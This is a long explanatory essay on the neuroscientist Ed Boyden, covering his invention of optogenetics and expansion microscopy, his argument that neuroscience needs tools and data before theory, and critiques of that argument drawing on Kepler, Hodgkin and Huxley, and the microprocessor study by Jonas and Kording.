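# Ed Boyden on whether understanding intelligence requires understanding the brain

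## How Boyden chose the brain and built his first tools, 1998 to 2011

Edward Boyden (born 1979) is an American neuroscientist and engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He co-invented optogenetics, a technique that gives chosen neurons a gene that lets light switch them on or off. He later led the invention of expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue until an ordinary microscope can resolve its fine structure. For most of his career he has argued that neuroscience cannot yet explain how brains produce thoughts, feelings and decisions, because it lacks the tools to gather the data it needs. In some talks and interviews he adds that such an explanation could improve artificial intelligence.

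That position contains three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that explaining human thought requires data from brains. The second is that explaining intelligence of any kind requires such data. The third is that nobody can build intelligence without it. A reader may accept the first claim and reject the other two, and nearly everything Boyden did up to 2011 bears only on the first.

### Neurons, synapses and circuits

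A neuron is a brain cell that receives signals, computes, and sends out electrical pulses, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. A typical neuron receives signals from thousands of others. If their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending a pulse along its wiring towards thousands more cells. Neurons connect at synapses, junctions where one cell passes a signal, usually chemical, to another. Some neurons excite the cells they contact and others quiet them. A neural circuit is a set of connected neurons that carries out a function, such as producing a bird's song.

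The density and variety of the brain's cells partly explain Boyden's impatience with older methods. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Ed Boyden on Minding your Brain (Ep. 64)* (2019) that a cubic millimetre of human brain holds about 100,000 neurons and about a billion connections, which works out at about 10,000 connections per neuron. The whole brain has around 90 billion neurons, according to Xinhua's *Why 2026 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine awards optogenetics* (2026), and neurons with very different functions may lie close together. A drug reaches all of them at once, and current from an electrode spreads along whatever path conducts it best, so neither can target one kind of cell without affecting its neighbours. The brain has thousands of kinds of cell, perhaps tens of thousands, and nobody has a complete list of them.

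### The weak link in a loop

Boyden worked on two other subjects before he turned to the brain. At fourteen he entered a college programme at the University of North Texas and joined a laboratory that was trying to make DNA out of clay, which "of course didn't work", he says in Core Memory's *The Grand Quest To Simulate Life* (2026). At sixteen he moved to MIT, where he studied physics and electrical engineering and worked on quantum computing. He explains in Bitesize Bio's *Ed Boyden (MIT)* that he chose both projects because they combined science with philosophy. The brain, which he took up in 1998, was his third attempt to combine the two.

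Boyden's choice of the brain came from an idea he had in his early teens, which he now calls the "loop of understanding". In his version, quoted in Wikipedia's *Edward Boyden*, people understand things deeply through mathematics, minds do the mathematics, brains give rise to minds, biology governs brains, chemistry implements biology, physics rules chemistry, and physics runs on mathematics, which closes the loop. When looking for a career, he asked where the loop was weakest. Boyden (2016) recalls in *How the Brain Is Computing the Mind* that he settled on the brain because so much about it was unknown.

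This is a good reason for choosing a field, but it is a less rigorous argument about intelligence than it appears. The least understood part of the loop need not hold back the rest. Chemists, for example, built the periodic table without any theory of how chemists think. And the loop passes through the brain only because humans do the mathematics, so anything else that did mathematics could take the brain's place.

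Boyden went further in a 2016 interview with HuffPost. If researchers understood human intelligence and its gaps, he suggested, they might engineer more advanced intelligences in a computer, which could help people with questions they have not been able to answer, such as how gravity fits with quantum mechanics. He calls the device a "brain coprocessor". He is right to hedge the idea heavily. It makes brain research one possible route to better machines, which is a much weaker claim than that it is the only route.

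His first neuroscience project, in 1998, was smaller. He modelled the neural circuit behind the zebra finch's song. The model fitted the data, but he had no way to test it. Many different circuits could in principle produce the same song, so a good fit rules out few of them. To choose among them, someone has to change one part of the living circuit and see whether the song changes as the model predicts. In 1998 nobody could do that to one chosen kind of cell without affecting its neighbours.

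### Working backwards

When Boyden began his doctorate at Stanford in 1999, he told people that he wanted to build technologies for the brain, and many of them thought it was a bad idea. He came to see their point. In the 2016 essay, he writes that the physicists and inventors who had entered the field before him "were thinking forwards from what was fun for them to do". Their tools addressed problems that neuroscientists did not have. So he spent his doctorate on an ordinary biological question, how the brain stores memories of movements, to learn what was worth asking. In *Faces of the Foundation* (2018), a profile by the Hertz Foundation, which funded his doctorate, he calls the resulting habit "backwards thinking".

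The habit is the third of ten rules in *How to Think*, a blog post that Boyden (2007) wrote while he waited for equipment to reach his new laboratory at MIT. The rule is "Work backward from your goal". He argues that someone who works forward may or may not invent something profound, but someone who works backward has at least aimed at something that matters to them. Much of the list is about keeping notes, planning and making mistakes quickly. The fifth rule is a small version of his later case for tools. It advises drawing all the tasks on one sheet, finding those that depend on nothing else but have the most depending on them, and finishing those first. Two readers asked in the comments what working backward meant, and a third guessed, using the example of a man who wants to be a pilot and finds that he must begin by cleaning someone's garage.

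Boyden gave a proper answer twelve years later in *Architecting Discovery* (2019), an essay in the journal *Neuron* written with Adam Marblestone, then a colleague at the MIT Media Lab. It advises engineers who want to make tools for neuroscience, and opens with a warning about "moonshots". The Apollo programme relied on physics that people already understood. In 1600, before calculus and mechanics, all the money in the world might not have got anyone to the Moon, and parts of neuroscience may be closer to the physics of 1600 than to that of 1960. Boyden and Marblestone recommend getting to the "ground truth", Boyden's phrase for a full account of a system's basic parts and how they interact. They concede that neuroscientists disagree about which parts are basic. These might be molecules, synapses or types of cell, and a project that scaled up tools for the wrong level would waste the effort.

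Boyden and Marblestone advise engineers to collect many hypotheses that researchers want to test and look for a structure they share, rather than taking requests one at a time, so that one tool can serve many laboratories. Optogenetics, for example, lets researchers test whether a given kind of cell or pathway causes a given behaviour or illness. The next step is to survey possible solutions, for instance by imagining the opposite of what everyone else is doing, or by working out the physical limit of each existing method and asking why practice falls short of it. To choose among the solutions, they recommend "the principle of applied laziness", which holds that the tools that work well in a system as messy as the brain tend to be simple. They expect failures along the way and want them to reveal something new.

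Working backwards requires the researcher to know which problem is important before the tools exist to explore it. In a field with so many unknowns, that judgement can easily be wrong, a risk that gets little attention in either text. Boyden guards against it by aiming at broad classes of problem, which probably helps.

### The tiling tree

Boyden's group surveys the possible solutions to a problem by drawing a diagram it calls a tiling tree. The group starts with the set of all possible solutions and splits it into subsets that do not overlap and leave nothing out, as tiles cover a wall. It splits each subset in the same way until every branch ends in a single idea. Boyden and Marblestone give the example of energy sources, which they divide into renewable and non-renewable. They then divide the renewable sources into solar and non-solar, so whoever is drawing the tree has to think of renewable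 sources that are not solar, such as tides. The group then scores the ideas at the ends of the branches for impact, uniqueness and feasibility, using a calculation where that is enough and a pilot experiment where it is not.

Splitting options into those that have a property and those that lack it is logically complete, but people may still overlook options in the second group. Completeness also depends on definitions, as the group found with a tree for recording the activity of neurons. The tree divided the ways of getting data out of a brain into wired and wireless. Calculations between 2006 and 2008 suggested that ultrasound, radio and other wireless methods carry far less information than wires, and that recording from a whole mouse brain, with perhaps 70 million neurons, would need wires. The group then built three-dimensional arrays of electrodes. But its definitions of wired and wireless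 covered only energy, or particles carrying information, that moved along a physical conduit or through free space. They left out a method that several laboratories have since made work, in which brain cells release a chemical into the bloodstream and a blood test detects it.

### From forms of energy to a protein

Optogenetics is Boyden's main example of the method. He and Karl Deisseroth, then a fellow student at Stanford, began discussing the idea in 2000. They started with the problem of how to drive only one kind of neuron, to learn what it does, when many kinds are mixed together. Different kinds of cell use different genes, so a researcher could make a added gene active only in the target cells. That gene would code for a protein that turns some form of delivered energy into an electrical change. The energy could then reach the whole region, and only the cells with the protein would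 respond.

They still had to choose a form of energy and a protein. Only a few forms of energy can reach the inside of a brain, among them magnetic fields, mechanical force and light. For each one, they estimated how precisely it could be aimed, how fast it could act and how large an electrical effect it could have through a suitable protein. Light could be aimed most precisely. For magnetism, they considered a small magnetic protein fixed to an ion channel (a pore that lets charged particles through the cell's membrane) and calculated that the field needed to pull the channel open might be inconveniently large.

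They could design a new protein or look for one in nature. Single-celled organisms already had light-driven proteins that seemed to pass sizeable currents in modest light, so they asked colleagues for the genes. One of these proteins was channelrhodopsin-2, from a green alga that swims towards light. Blue light opens the protein's channel, charged particles flow in, and the cell's voltage changes. In the summer of 2004 Boyden put the gene into neurons in a dish and shone blue light on them. The neurons fired on the first try. The 2005 paper, with Boyden as first author and Deisseroth as last, showed that flashes of light could trigger pulses with millisecond precision. The technique worked in living mice in 2007. That year Boyden's own group also reported a light-driven pump that silences neurons under yellow light, and it reported a stronger one in 2010.

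The story shows that a systematic search can end in an important tool, and it gives enough of the reasoning for anyone to redo the estimate for the magnetic protein and check it. It does not show that the search made success more likely. Showing that would require the trees that led nowhere and some comparison with inventors who never drew one. Boyden and Marblestone also cite the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky, who used a similar method and anticipated dark matter, but he too was chosen as an example after he had succeeded. A dated file of trees, with the scores given at the time and the outcome of each project, would be much better evidence than either case.

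Boyden and Marblestone readily say that luck also played a large part in this case. Channelrhodopsin needs a helper molecule, all-trans-retinal, before it can respond to light. Mammalian neurons turned out to contain enough of it already, which nobody could have predicted. Otherwise, every experiment would have required dosing the animal's brain with a chemical first. The tree also wasn't necessary for thinking of light, since other researchers had controlled neurons optically from 2002, though Boyden says in the Bitesize Bio interview that their methods were complicated or required ultraviolet light or added chemicals. And the options that he and Deisseroth ruled out in 2000 have partly reopened, because biologists have since described many more proteins that respond to force or to magnetic fields.

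Peter Hegemann began by asking how an alga, which has no brain, swims towards light, and he and Georg Nagel identified the channelrhodopsins. Their research came from curiosity about a pond organism rather than from working backwards from the human brain. Without it, the tree would have included an attractive option with no means of carrying it out. The award notice, *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet, 2026), names Hegemann, Nagel and Deisseroth but not Boyden, who had shared several earlier prizes for the same work. The Nobel rules allow at most three winners.

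Boyden was not yet famous in 2005. Most of the universities he applied to turned him down because he proposed a group that would only build technology for the brain. The MIT Media Lab, better known for computing and design, hired him for a post it had failed to fill.

### What switching cells on and off can show

In 2011 Boyden presented optogenetics to a general audience in a TED talk. He called the brain a computer, then explained where the comparison fails. A computer has fairly few kinds of parts, which people understand because people designed them, whereas the brain has thousands of kinds of cells that differ in shape, molecules and connections, and it has no design document. He proposed studying the circuit one kind of cell at a time. Researchers could switch the cells on to see what they can start or sustain, which tests whether their activity is sufficient for a behaviour, and switch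 them off to see what stops, which tests whether it is necessary.

One experiment from the talk shows the first half of the logic. Boyden's group and collaborators made dopamine neurons light-sensitive in mice, and gave each mouse a pulse of light whenever it poked its nose into one side of a box. The mice came back to do it hundreds of times, so brief activity in those cells was enough to drive learning. In another experiment, mice had learned to freeze at a tone that once came before a shock. After light activated part of the prefrontal cortex for about ten minutes, a mouse no longer froze. The publicity for the talk, which Danaylov reprints in *Ed Boyden* (2014), described this as curing mice of "analogs of PTSD", which overstates the suppression of a single fear response.

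Both tests have limits. A cell that passes the test of sufficiency has been shown to be sufficient only in a brain that is otherwise working normally. A cell may also contribute to a behaviour and still fail the test of necessity, because other cells take over when it is silenced. The proteins that silence a neuron move chloride or protons across its membrane, and Boyden and Marblestone note that this can sometimes disturb communication at the synapse as well as stopping the neuron's pulses.

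Passing both tests still leaves a gap, as Boyden's favourite example shows. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology put a light-sensitive protein into neurons in a small part of the ventromedial hypothalamus, deep in the mouse brain, and ran an optical fibre down to it. When the light was on, male mice attacked other males, females and even a glove. Electrical stimulation of the same region did not produce attacks, which illustrates the precision of light. When the team silenced the region by another genetic method, fighting between males declined reversibly, so the region passed both tests.

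These results do not show what the cells compute. The cells might signal a threat, which the mouse attacks in self-defence; produce something like rage, which leads to the attack; or simply pass on a command to the muscles. Each account predicts that the mouse will attack when light activates the cells and fight less when they are silenced, so the two tests cannot tell the accounts apart. Similarly, a person could learn that turning an ignition key starts a car, and that the car will not start without it, without learning anything about engines. The team's recordings also made the region look less like a simple trigger for violence. Fighting and mating engaged overlapping sets of neurons there, and cells that were active during attack tended to be suppressed during mating.

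Boyden recognised this gap in his 2016 essay, where he asks which neurons feed into these cells, whether those neurons are detectors of some kind, where the cells send their own signals, and whether those signals trigger an emotion or only a motor command. Watching mice fight would never have located the cells, and to that extent the experiment supports his view that explaining behaviour requires data from inside the brain. But his questions are about how the cells are wired and what signals they receive when no one is shining a light on them. Switching the cells on and off with optogenetics would not answer either question.

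## The 2016 argument that tools and data must come before theory

Boyden's questions about the attack cells concerned one small cluster of neurons in a mouse. In the same essay, which the website Edge published in February 2016, he gave a general reason why neuroscience cannot yet answer questions like these. "You need the tools first," Boyden says there, and then come data, theory and understanding, in that order. He talks his way through the case rather than setting it out formally, but it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

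1. In the sciences that succeeded, people built tools, used them to collect data, and only then arrived at theories that explained the data.
2. Neuroscience has had some good tools, such as electrodes and the MRI scanner, but never a concerted effort to map, record and control everything in a brain.
3. For almost 130 years researchers have tried to explain thoughts, feelings and movements while ignoring everything below some level of detail, and none of their theories has won general acceptance.
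4. The brain has so many parts, which can interact in so many ways, that most hypotheses about it are wrong just by chance.
5. Therefore neuroscience should build the tools and collect the data first, and make its theories afterwards.

The second premise was hard to dispute in 2016. The other three need more care, and all four are about explaining brains.

Boyden contrasts his approach with that of Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research who, Boyden says, liked the idea that people could arrive at intelligence by "sheer thinking". It isn't clear that the two men disagreed, because Minsky could be right about machines even if Boyden is right about brains. Someone can work out a good way to sort a list of names without learning how any librarian does it. Similarly, Minsky might have reasoned his way to a design for an intelligent machine without learning anything about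 how a brain produces a thought.

### Kepler, Darwin and the microscope

Boyden cites familiar precedents. Kepler, Galileo and others observed the planets for decades before Newton found his laws. Darwin traveled the world studying species before he wrote *On the Origin of Species*. Chemists spent the 1700s and 1800s measuring pressures, volumes and proportions, and Boyden cannot conceive of the periodic table without that work. Biologists needed the microscope to discover that living things are made of cells.

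The microscope is Boyden's best case, since it is hard to see how anyone could have found cells by thinking alone. Darwin fits fairly well too. Two years after returning from his voyage, he read Thomas Malthus on population, which prompted the idea of natural selection.

Kepler is a poor example of data coming before theory. He defended Copernicus's sun-centred system in a book of 1596, four years before he went to work with Tycho Brahe, whose measurements of the planets he later used. Because he already had this theory, he knew to use the measurements to look for the path of Mars around the sun. But he needed the data to discover that the path was not a circle. His best circular orbit missed some of Brahe's positions by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. He trusted Brahe to be more accurate than that, so he gave up the circle and eventually reached the ellipse.

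The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Kepler needed good data, but he also needed a theory to use them as he did. This matters more for brains than for planets, because a brain has far more to measure than anyone can measure at once, and something has to guide the choice.

### How much detail a theory can leave out

Boyden does not want every detail. Later in the essay, he hopes nobody will have to count each sodium, potassium and chloride ion in a neuron. The dispute is over how much detail is enough, and one of the great successes of neuroscience stopped well above the level of molecules.

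In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve. They worked on a nerve fibre from a squid, thick enough to take a wire down the middle. A recent invention, the voltage clamp, let them hold the voltage across the fibre's membrane at any value they chose and measure the current that flowed. By replacing sodium in the surrounding fluid, they separated the current that sodium carried from the current that potassium carried, and they wrote an equation for each. The one for potassium is

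I = g n⁴ (V − E)

where I is the current, g is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, V is the voltage, and E is the voltage at which as much potassium enters as leaves. The remaining term, n, is a number between 0 and 1 that rises and falls at rates set by the voltage, which Hodgkin and Huxley estimated from their measurements. They then let the voltage in the equations run free. Out came a pulse of the right shape, travelling at 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 in the real fibre. They did not know what let the ions through. Other researchers identified the channel proteins decades later.

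As Boyden would predict, a new tool produced new data, and a theory followed. But the story also counts against his third premise. The theory of the nerve pulse worked very well even though it left out the molecules, so theories of thought may have failed for reasons other than missing detail. However, a pulse in one fibre is a much easier problem than a thought.

One reply comes from an earlier paper, *Designing Tools for Assumption-Proof Brain Mapping*, in which Marblestone and Boyden (2014) point out that for most of what brains do, nobody knows which details are safe to ignore. A wiring diagram and a record of every pulse would still miss a good deal. Nitric oxide, a gas, passes straight through cell membranes and changes the strength of synapses. Neighbouring neurons can affect each other through electric fields, with no synapse between them. Some neurons in adult animals switch to a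 different chemical signal. In a longer version of the paper, they compare this to sequencing the genome after identifying only three of DNA's four letters. They want tools that researchers can extend when a new mechanism turns up. But they grant that explaining a few seconds of brain activity might not require knowing how it alters genes over the following days.

The longer version includes a calculation to show why partial knowledge might explain little. If the brain works along N dimensions and researchers understand 80 per cent of the mechanisms along each, they can explain 0.8 to the power N of the whole, which is about 21 per cent for seven dimensions. Marblestone and Boyden rightly call the picture crude, because it assumes that the gaps multiply, as if everything the brain does depended on all seven dimensions at once. Hodgkin and Huxley succeeded in explaining the nerve pulse because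 it did not depend on all of them. The calculation is also discouraging for people who map the brain, since even 95 per cent knowledge of each of twenty dimensions would let them explain only 36 per cent of the whole.

Boyden and Marblestone give a better example in their 2019 essay, the crab's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the animal's stomach. Researchers can record from every cell in it, trace the connections and measure the molecules. The 2014 paper describes two of these neurons in which the activity of potassium-channel genes varies widely from crab to crab but matches closely within any one crab. Anyone who measured the first cell in some crabs and the second in others would have missed the match.

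The same circuit also shows the limits of a full list of parts. In a 2004 paper that Boyden and Marblestone cite, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a model of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. A perfect inventory of one crab would give only one set of settings that works, and explaining the rhythm requires finding what the working sets have in common.

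### Guessing among 20,000 genes

Boyden's fourth premise uses the genome, which has 20,000 to 30,000 genes. He asks what the chances are of picking the gene that matters most for intelligence or Alzheimer's disease. He adds that the chosen gene will depend on others, so the possibilities multiply.

He gives no totals, but a set of n genes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs and 1.3 trillion triples. If only one pair were responsible for a disease, a random guess would have a one in 200 million chance of being right. At a thousand pairs a day, a laboratory would need almost 550 years to test them all.

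But scientists use clues rather than guess at random. They look at families in which the disease is common, at the genes that are active in the affected cells, and at what similar genes do in animals. If these clues reduce the candidates to 100 genes, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples remain. Cutting the number of genes by a factor of 200 therefore cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 40,000 and the number of triples by a factor of about eight million. The calculation also assumes a single right answer, but many genes may contribute to a trait, which would make a correct guess more likely.

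Boyden could fairly reply that the clues are data, but they are partial data, which people collected because they had some idea where to look. Collecting everything also produces more false positives. If researchers tested all 200 million pairs for a link with a disease, at the usual threshold that lets through one in twenty pairs that have no link, about ten million pairs would pass even if none of them mattered. The researchers would need a far stricter threshold, or a reason to favour some pairs over others.

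The premise makes most sense as a claim about probability, and Boyden mostly treats it that way. He says that mapping the brain is not the same as understanding it, but that maps can make hypotheses "less likely to be wrong". Marblestone and Boyden likewise say that hypothesis-driven research will ultimately be essential.

### Making the brain bigger

Boyden's main tool for making such maps is expansion microscopy. Ordinary light microscopes cannot separate objects much closer together than about 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and much of what matters at a synapse is smaller than that. In his 2016 TED talk, *Baby diapers inspired this new way to study the brain*, Boyden poured water onto a teaspoon of the polymer used in nappies and let the audience watch it swell. He then explained how his group swells preserved brain tissue in a similar way.

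The researchers first attach a tiny chemical handle to each molecule they want to see. They soak the tissue in small units called monomers, which seep into the spaces between the molecules, and then trigger a reaction that joins the monomers into long polymer chains. The chains wind through the tissue and bind to the handles. Another chemical treatment loosens the molecules from one another so that the tissue doesn't resist stretching. When the researchers add water, the chains absorb it and move apart, carrying the molecules with them like dots of ink on a balloon. Finally, the researchers use glowing tags in different colours to identify the molecules.

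Boyden's slides, *Tools for Mapping and Fixing the Brain*, give an expansion of about 4.5 times in each direction, or some 90 times in volume. In principle, this brings the 200-nanometre limit down to about 44 nanometres in the original tissue. That is just enough for one of his aims, telling crowded synapses apart, which requires a resolution of 50 to 100 nanometres according to the longer 2014 paper. Individual proteins need finer resolution. In the Edge essay, he estimates that the gaps between the polymer chains, a couple of nanometres wide, set the final limit, but says his group had checked the method only down to about ten times that size.

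The tissue is dead, so the method shows where the parts are but not how they act. Boyden's definition of ground truth includes how the parts interact, so he also needs other tools.

Asked in Quanta Magazine's *A Neurobiologist Thinks Big — and Small* whether the idea came from nappies, Boyden replied, "No, not at all!" From about 2012 his group had been using electron microscopes and light microscopes that get round the 200-nanometre limit. The work was hard and slow, and the electron microscopes showed shapes but little about which molecules were there. "Almost as a joke", the group began to ask why it didn't expand the brain instead. Two graduate students, Fei Chen and Paul Tillberg, worked on the idea with him, drawing on studies of swelling polymers that the physicist Toyoichi Tanaka had published at MIT decades before.

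Boyden calls this kind of setback a "constructive failure". He and Marblestone value it because what it teaches may point to a better path. Elsewhere, including in his 2026 Core Memory interview, he presents expansion as the result of deliberately looking for the most opposite thing to do. Both accounts may be true, but the idea's origin as a joke among people stuck with slow microscopes is weak evidence for a method of invention.

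### Luck, skill and "anti-moon shots"

Boyden (2016) also applies the argument about bad odds to medicine in *Engineering revolutions and de-risking biology*, a talk to an effective altruism conference. He says that a new drug typically starts as a guess about one target among hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecule. More than 90 per cent of treatments for brain disorders that reach human trials fail. The engineers who built lasers and computers also took risks, but the physics they relied on was unlikely to turn out wrong. He wants maps of the body's parts to give medicine a similarly reliable basis, so that success depends more on skill than on luck.

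Boyden's cautionary example is Julius Wagner-Jauregg, who won the 1927 Nobel Prize for using malaria to treat the dementia caused by late syphilis. The fever killed the bacteria that cause syphilis, but some patients died of the malaria. The first antibiotic came a year after the prize. Boyden concludes that rushing to treat a disease can distract people from finding out how it works. He thinks medicine already attempts too many moon shots, meaning expensive leaps without the science to support them, and says, "I think we should do anti-moon shots!" Marblestone and Boyden suggest that a prize offered in 1600 for reaching the Moon would have led people to tie kites to chairs.

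The story does not quite support the lesson. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin by luck, when a stray mould landed on one of his dishes, and doctors did not use it against syphilis until 1943. Biologists had known since 1905 which bacterium caused the disease, so doctors knew what a drug had to kill without needing a map of the brain. An anti-moon shot would also not have helped a patient who already had syphilitic dementia in 1920.

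Boyden is more convincing when he tries to make lucky discoveries quicker and cheaper. He and Marblestone argue that finding a drug takes luck that is slow and expensive to come by, whereas inventors of tools can search for lucky finds quickly, for example by screening microbes from many habitats for useful proteins.

### What if the data arrive and nobody understands them?

Boyden thinks that once the data are collected, researchers may find patterns that make sense of them, or they may find that the brain is an "enormous bag of tricks" that a computer can simulate by brute force but nobody can simplify. He expects patterns, because people can predict one another. People can find their way through a city, talk, and enjoy many of the same things, so he reasons that what goes on inside them cannot be arbitrary.

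This is a weak reason. Anyone who knows chess can predict that a good chess program will take an undefended queen, even if the program's inner workings are hard to understand. People also predict one another without knowing anything about neurons, so the patterns they rely on may be visible in behaviour but very hard to find in the brain's wiring. An answer Boyden gave at the conference is already some way towards the second outcome. Someone asked whether biology has laws that would fit on a sheet of paper, and he said it was probably too complex for that and that people would need software to help them comprehend it.

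A third possibility, which Boyden does not discuss, is that researchers could have complete data and still fail to find a simple explanation that exists. In *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, Kording (2011) expected new molecular tools to move neuroscience's bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. Six years later, Kording and a colleague tried interpreting data from a system that people already understood.

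In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, as if it were an animal. Other researchers had photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, and built a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording had the chip start up three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated this as its behaviour.

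They disabled the transistors one at a time. In 1,560 cases none of the games would start, and in 186 cases just one game failed. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in addition, and none is specific to a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that one of them is a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Other transistors switched in step with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it. The average activity of whole regions showed rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were only by-products. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. The most elaborate method reduced all the activity to six components, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding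 them did not reveal how the chip works.

Engineering students understand how the chip works. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, over and over. The methods did not recover that description even from flawless data. So if neuroscientists one day search a complete map of a brain and find no simple account of how it works, they could not conclude from that failure that the brain is a bag of tricks.

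Boyden could reply in several ways. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from chips to brains, though they think many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. They also say that the wiring diagram was the crucial first step towards the simulation, which supports his case. Their experiments observed the chip starting up games, and they accept that tests isolating a single operation would have told them more. Optogenetics lets researchers attempt similar tests in a living brain. The brain's cells also differ in their molecules, which may give clues to their functions that identical transistors cannot. This last reply is promising, but it would need its own test.

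None of this shows that tools and data must strictly come before theory. Boyden and Marblestone agree that a large quantity of data is not enough, and ask for data precise enough to identify the basic parts and their interactions. The data from the chip were as precise as data can be, yet Jonas and Kording list a better theory among the things that would have helped. If they had known that such chips contain circuits for adding numbers, they could have looked for them.

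### Should the study of behaviour come first?

Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017) propose a more drastic change of order in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*. They argue that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before looking for the neurons behind it. They rely on David Marr, a theorist of vision, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Marr thought the procedure was much harder to work out from the parts than from the problem, and compared working from the parts alone to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

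Their best example is mirror neurons, cells in a monkey's brain that fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. Many researchers took this to mean that the watching monkey understands what the other intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had done a separate behavioural test to show that the monkey understood anything, a gap that more precise recordings would not have filled.

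Boyden begins to answer this in the Edge essay by pointing out that much of what the brain does never reaches awareness. Certain brain regions become active seconds before people feel they have made a decision, and some people with damage to the parts of the brain needed for conscious sight still respond to things they do not know they are seeing. Someone who studied only behaviour would miss the mechanisms. That seems right, but the examples also support the other side, because researchers knew the activity came early only by asking people when they felt themselves decide.

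Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, gives Boyden a stronger reply. Terms such as "memory" come from everyday psychology, and the brain may not divide its work along those lines, so researchers who begin with them may search the brain for something that does not exist. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, think Buzsáki is too pessimistic and reject a research programme that puts the brain first. Krakauer and colleagues, including Poeppel, want researchers to concentrate on natural behaviour, but Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, doubts that anyone can define it for rodents or humans, because both adapt to so many different surroundings.

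In practice, the two kinds of work have to be done together. For example, certain neurons make a mouse attack a glove. They might signal a threat, produce something like rage, or pass on a command to the muscles. To find out which, researchers have to trace the neurons' connections and record their inputs, as Boyden wants. They also have to devise a behavioural test for which the three accounts predict different results, such as whether the mouse will work for the chance to attack. If the neurons only passed on a command to the muscles, the mouse would have no reason to work for that chance.

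## Testing the argument on small brains, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can yet trace and record every neuron that feeds into a mouse's attack cells. A worm or a fly has few enough neurons that researchers can attempt the whole brain, so Boyden's argument can first be tested in small animals. In a 2016 interview with HuffPost, he gave a working definition of "solving the brain", which he expected to change. By that definition, researchers will have solved the brain when they can model, perhaps in a computer, the processes that generate thoughts and feelings, and understand how to cure brain disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy.

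Treatments could arrive without simulations of the brain. In 2021 doctors reported that a blind man who had received the gene for a light-sensitive protein from Boyden's group could make out household objects and the lines of a crosswalk, though he could not read or recognise faces. His treatment did not require a simulation of his brain. Modelling the brain is therefore a better test of whether explaining thought requires data on the brain's parts.

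Boyden (2024), in *Tools for Analyzing, Repairing, and Simulating the Brain*, makes simulation the test of ground truth. If a simulation built from a set of data keeps making predictions that experiments confirm, researchers can start to treat the data as ground truth. If it works for some cells or stimuli and not for others, the failures may show what kind of data is missing. This alone would make the argument hard to refute, because even a failed simulation can be taken as a reason to collect more data. But Boyden also says that once a description has reached ground truth, further detail adds little, while lumping the parts together can do great damage. That claim makes it possible to find evidence against the argument. If a model that ignores most of the brain's molecules predicts a behaviour as well as anyone could want, the ground truth for that behaviour does not lie at the level of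 molecules.

### Record, perturb, preserve

Boyden described his "dream experiment" to Core Memory in 2026. It starts with a worm or a young fish. Researchers record as much of the living animal's neural activity as they can, then use optogenetics to perturb its cells and see what changes. Afterward they preserve the same brain, expand it and map its molecules. Finally, they build a model from all three sets of data.

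For the recordings, his group and others have engineered proteins that glow in proportion to a neuron's voltage. Fast microscopes can now image these proteins across an entire small brain more than 200 times a second. The model would consist of equations for the current in each branch of each neuron, with terms for its ion channels and receptors, much like Hodgkin and Huxley's term for potassium. A map can show where each molecule is but not what it does. To find that out, Boyden suggests reading the literature, testing the molecule in cultured cells, or training software to link a cell's molecules to the activity it showed while alive. The last method is a good reason to use one animal for all three steps.

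Boyden thinks a wiring diagram would not be enough because it is static. Millions of MacBooks have roughly the same wiring, he told Core Memory, but at any moment they are probably doing somewhat different things. Someone with only the wiring diagram could not tell whether a particular laptop was playing a film or adding up a spreadsheet.

This is a good argument for recording activity, but it has little to do with molecules. It also understates how much brains differ. Learning changes the strength of synapses and can add or remove them, so some of the brain's equivalent of a laptop's software is in its wiring, where a good enough map might show it. Boyden made a separate case for molecules on Conversations with Tyler in 2019. A wiring diagram does not show whether a connection is fast or slow, strong or weak, and researchers need to know which molecules are there to find out.

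The simulation would also help researchers choose experiments. Stimulating every possible sequence of five neurons in a network of 100,000 would take about 10²⁵ experiments, even ignoring differences in timing. At a million experiments a second, that would take about 300 billion years. Researchers could use a simulation to find a few sequences worth trying in the animal.

### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

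The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and, by Boyden's 2016 figure, roughly 6,000 connections. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after a decade of work in which they traced the neurons with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images (Kyllmann and Keesey, *Connectomes*, 2026). If a wiring diagram were enough to simulate the worm, someone should have done it long ago.

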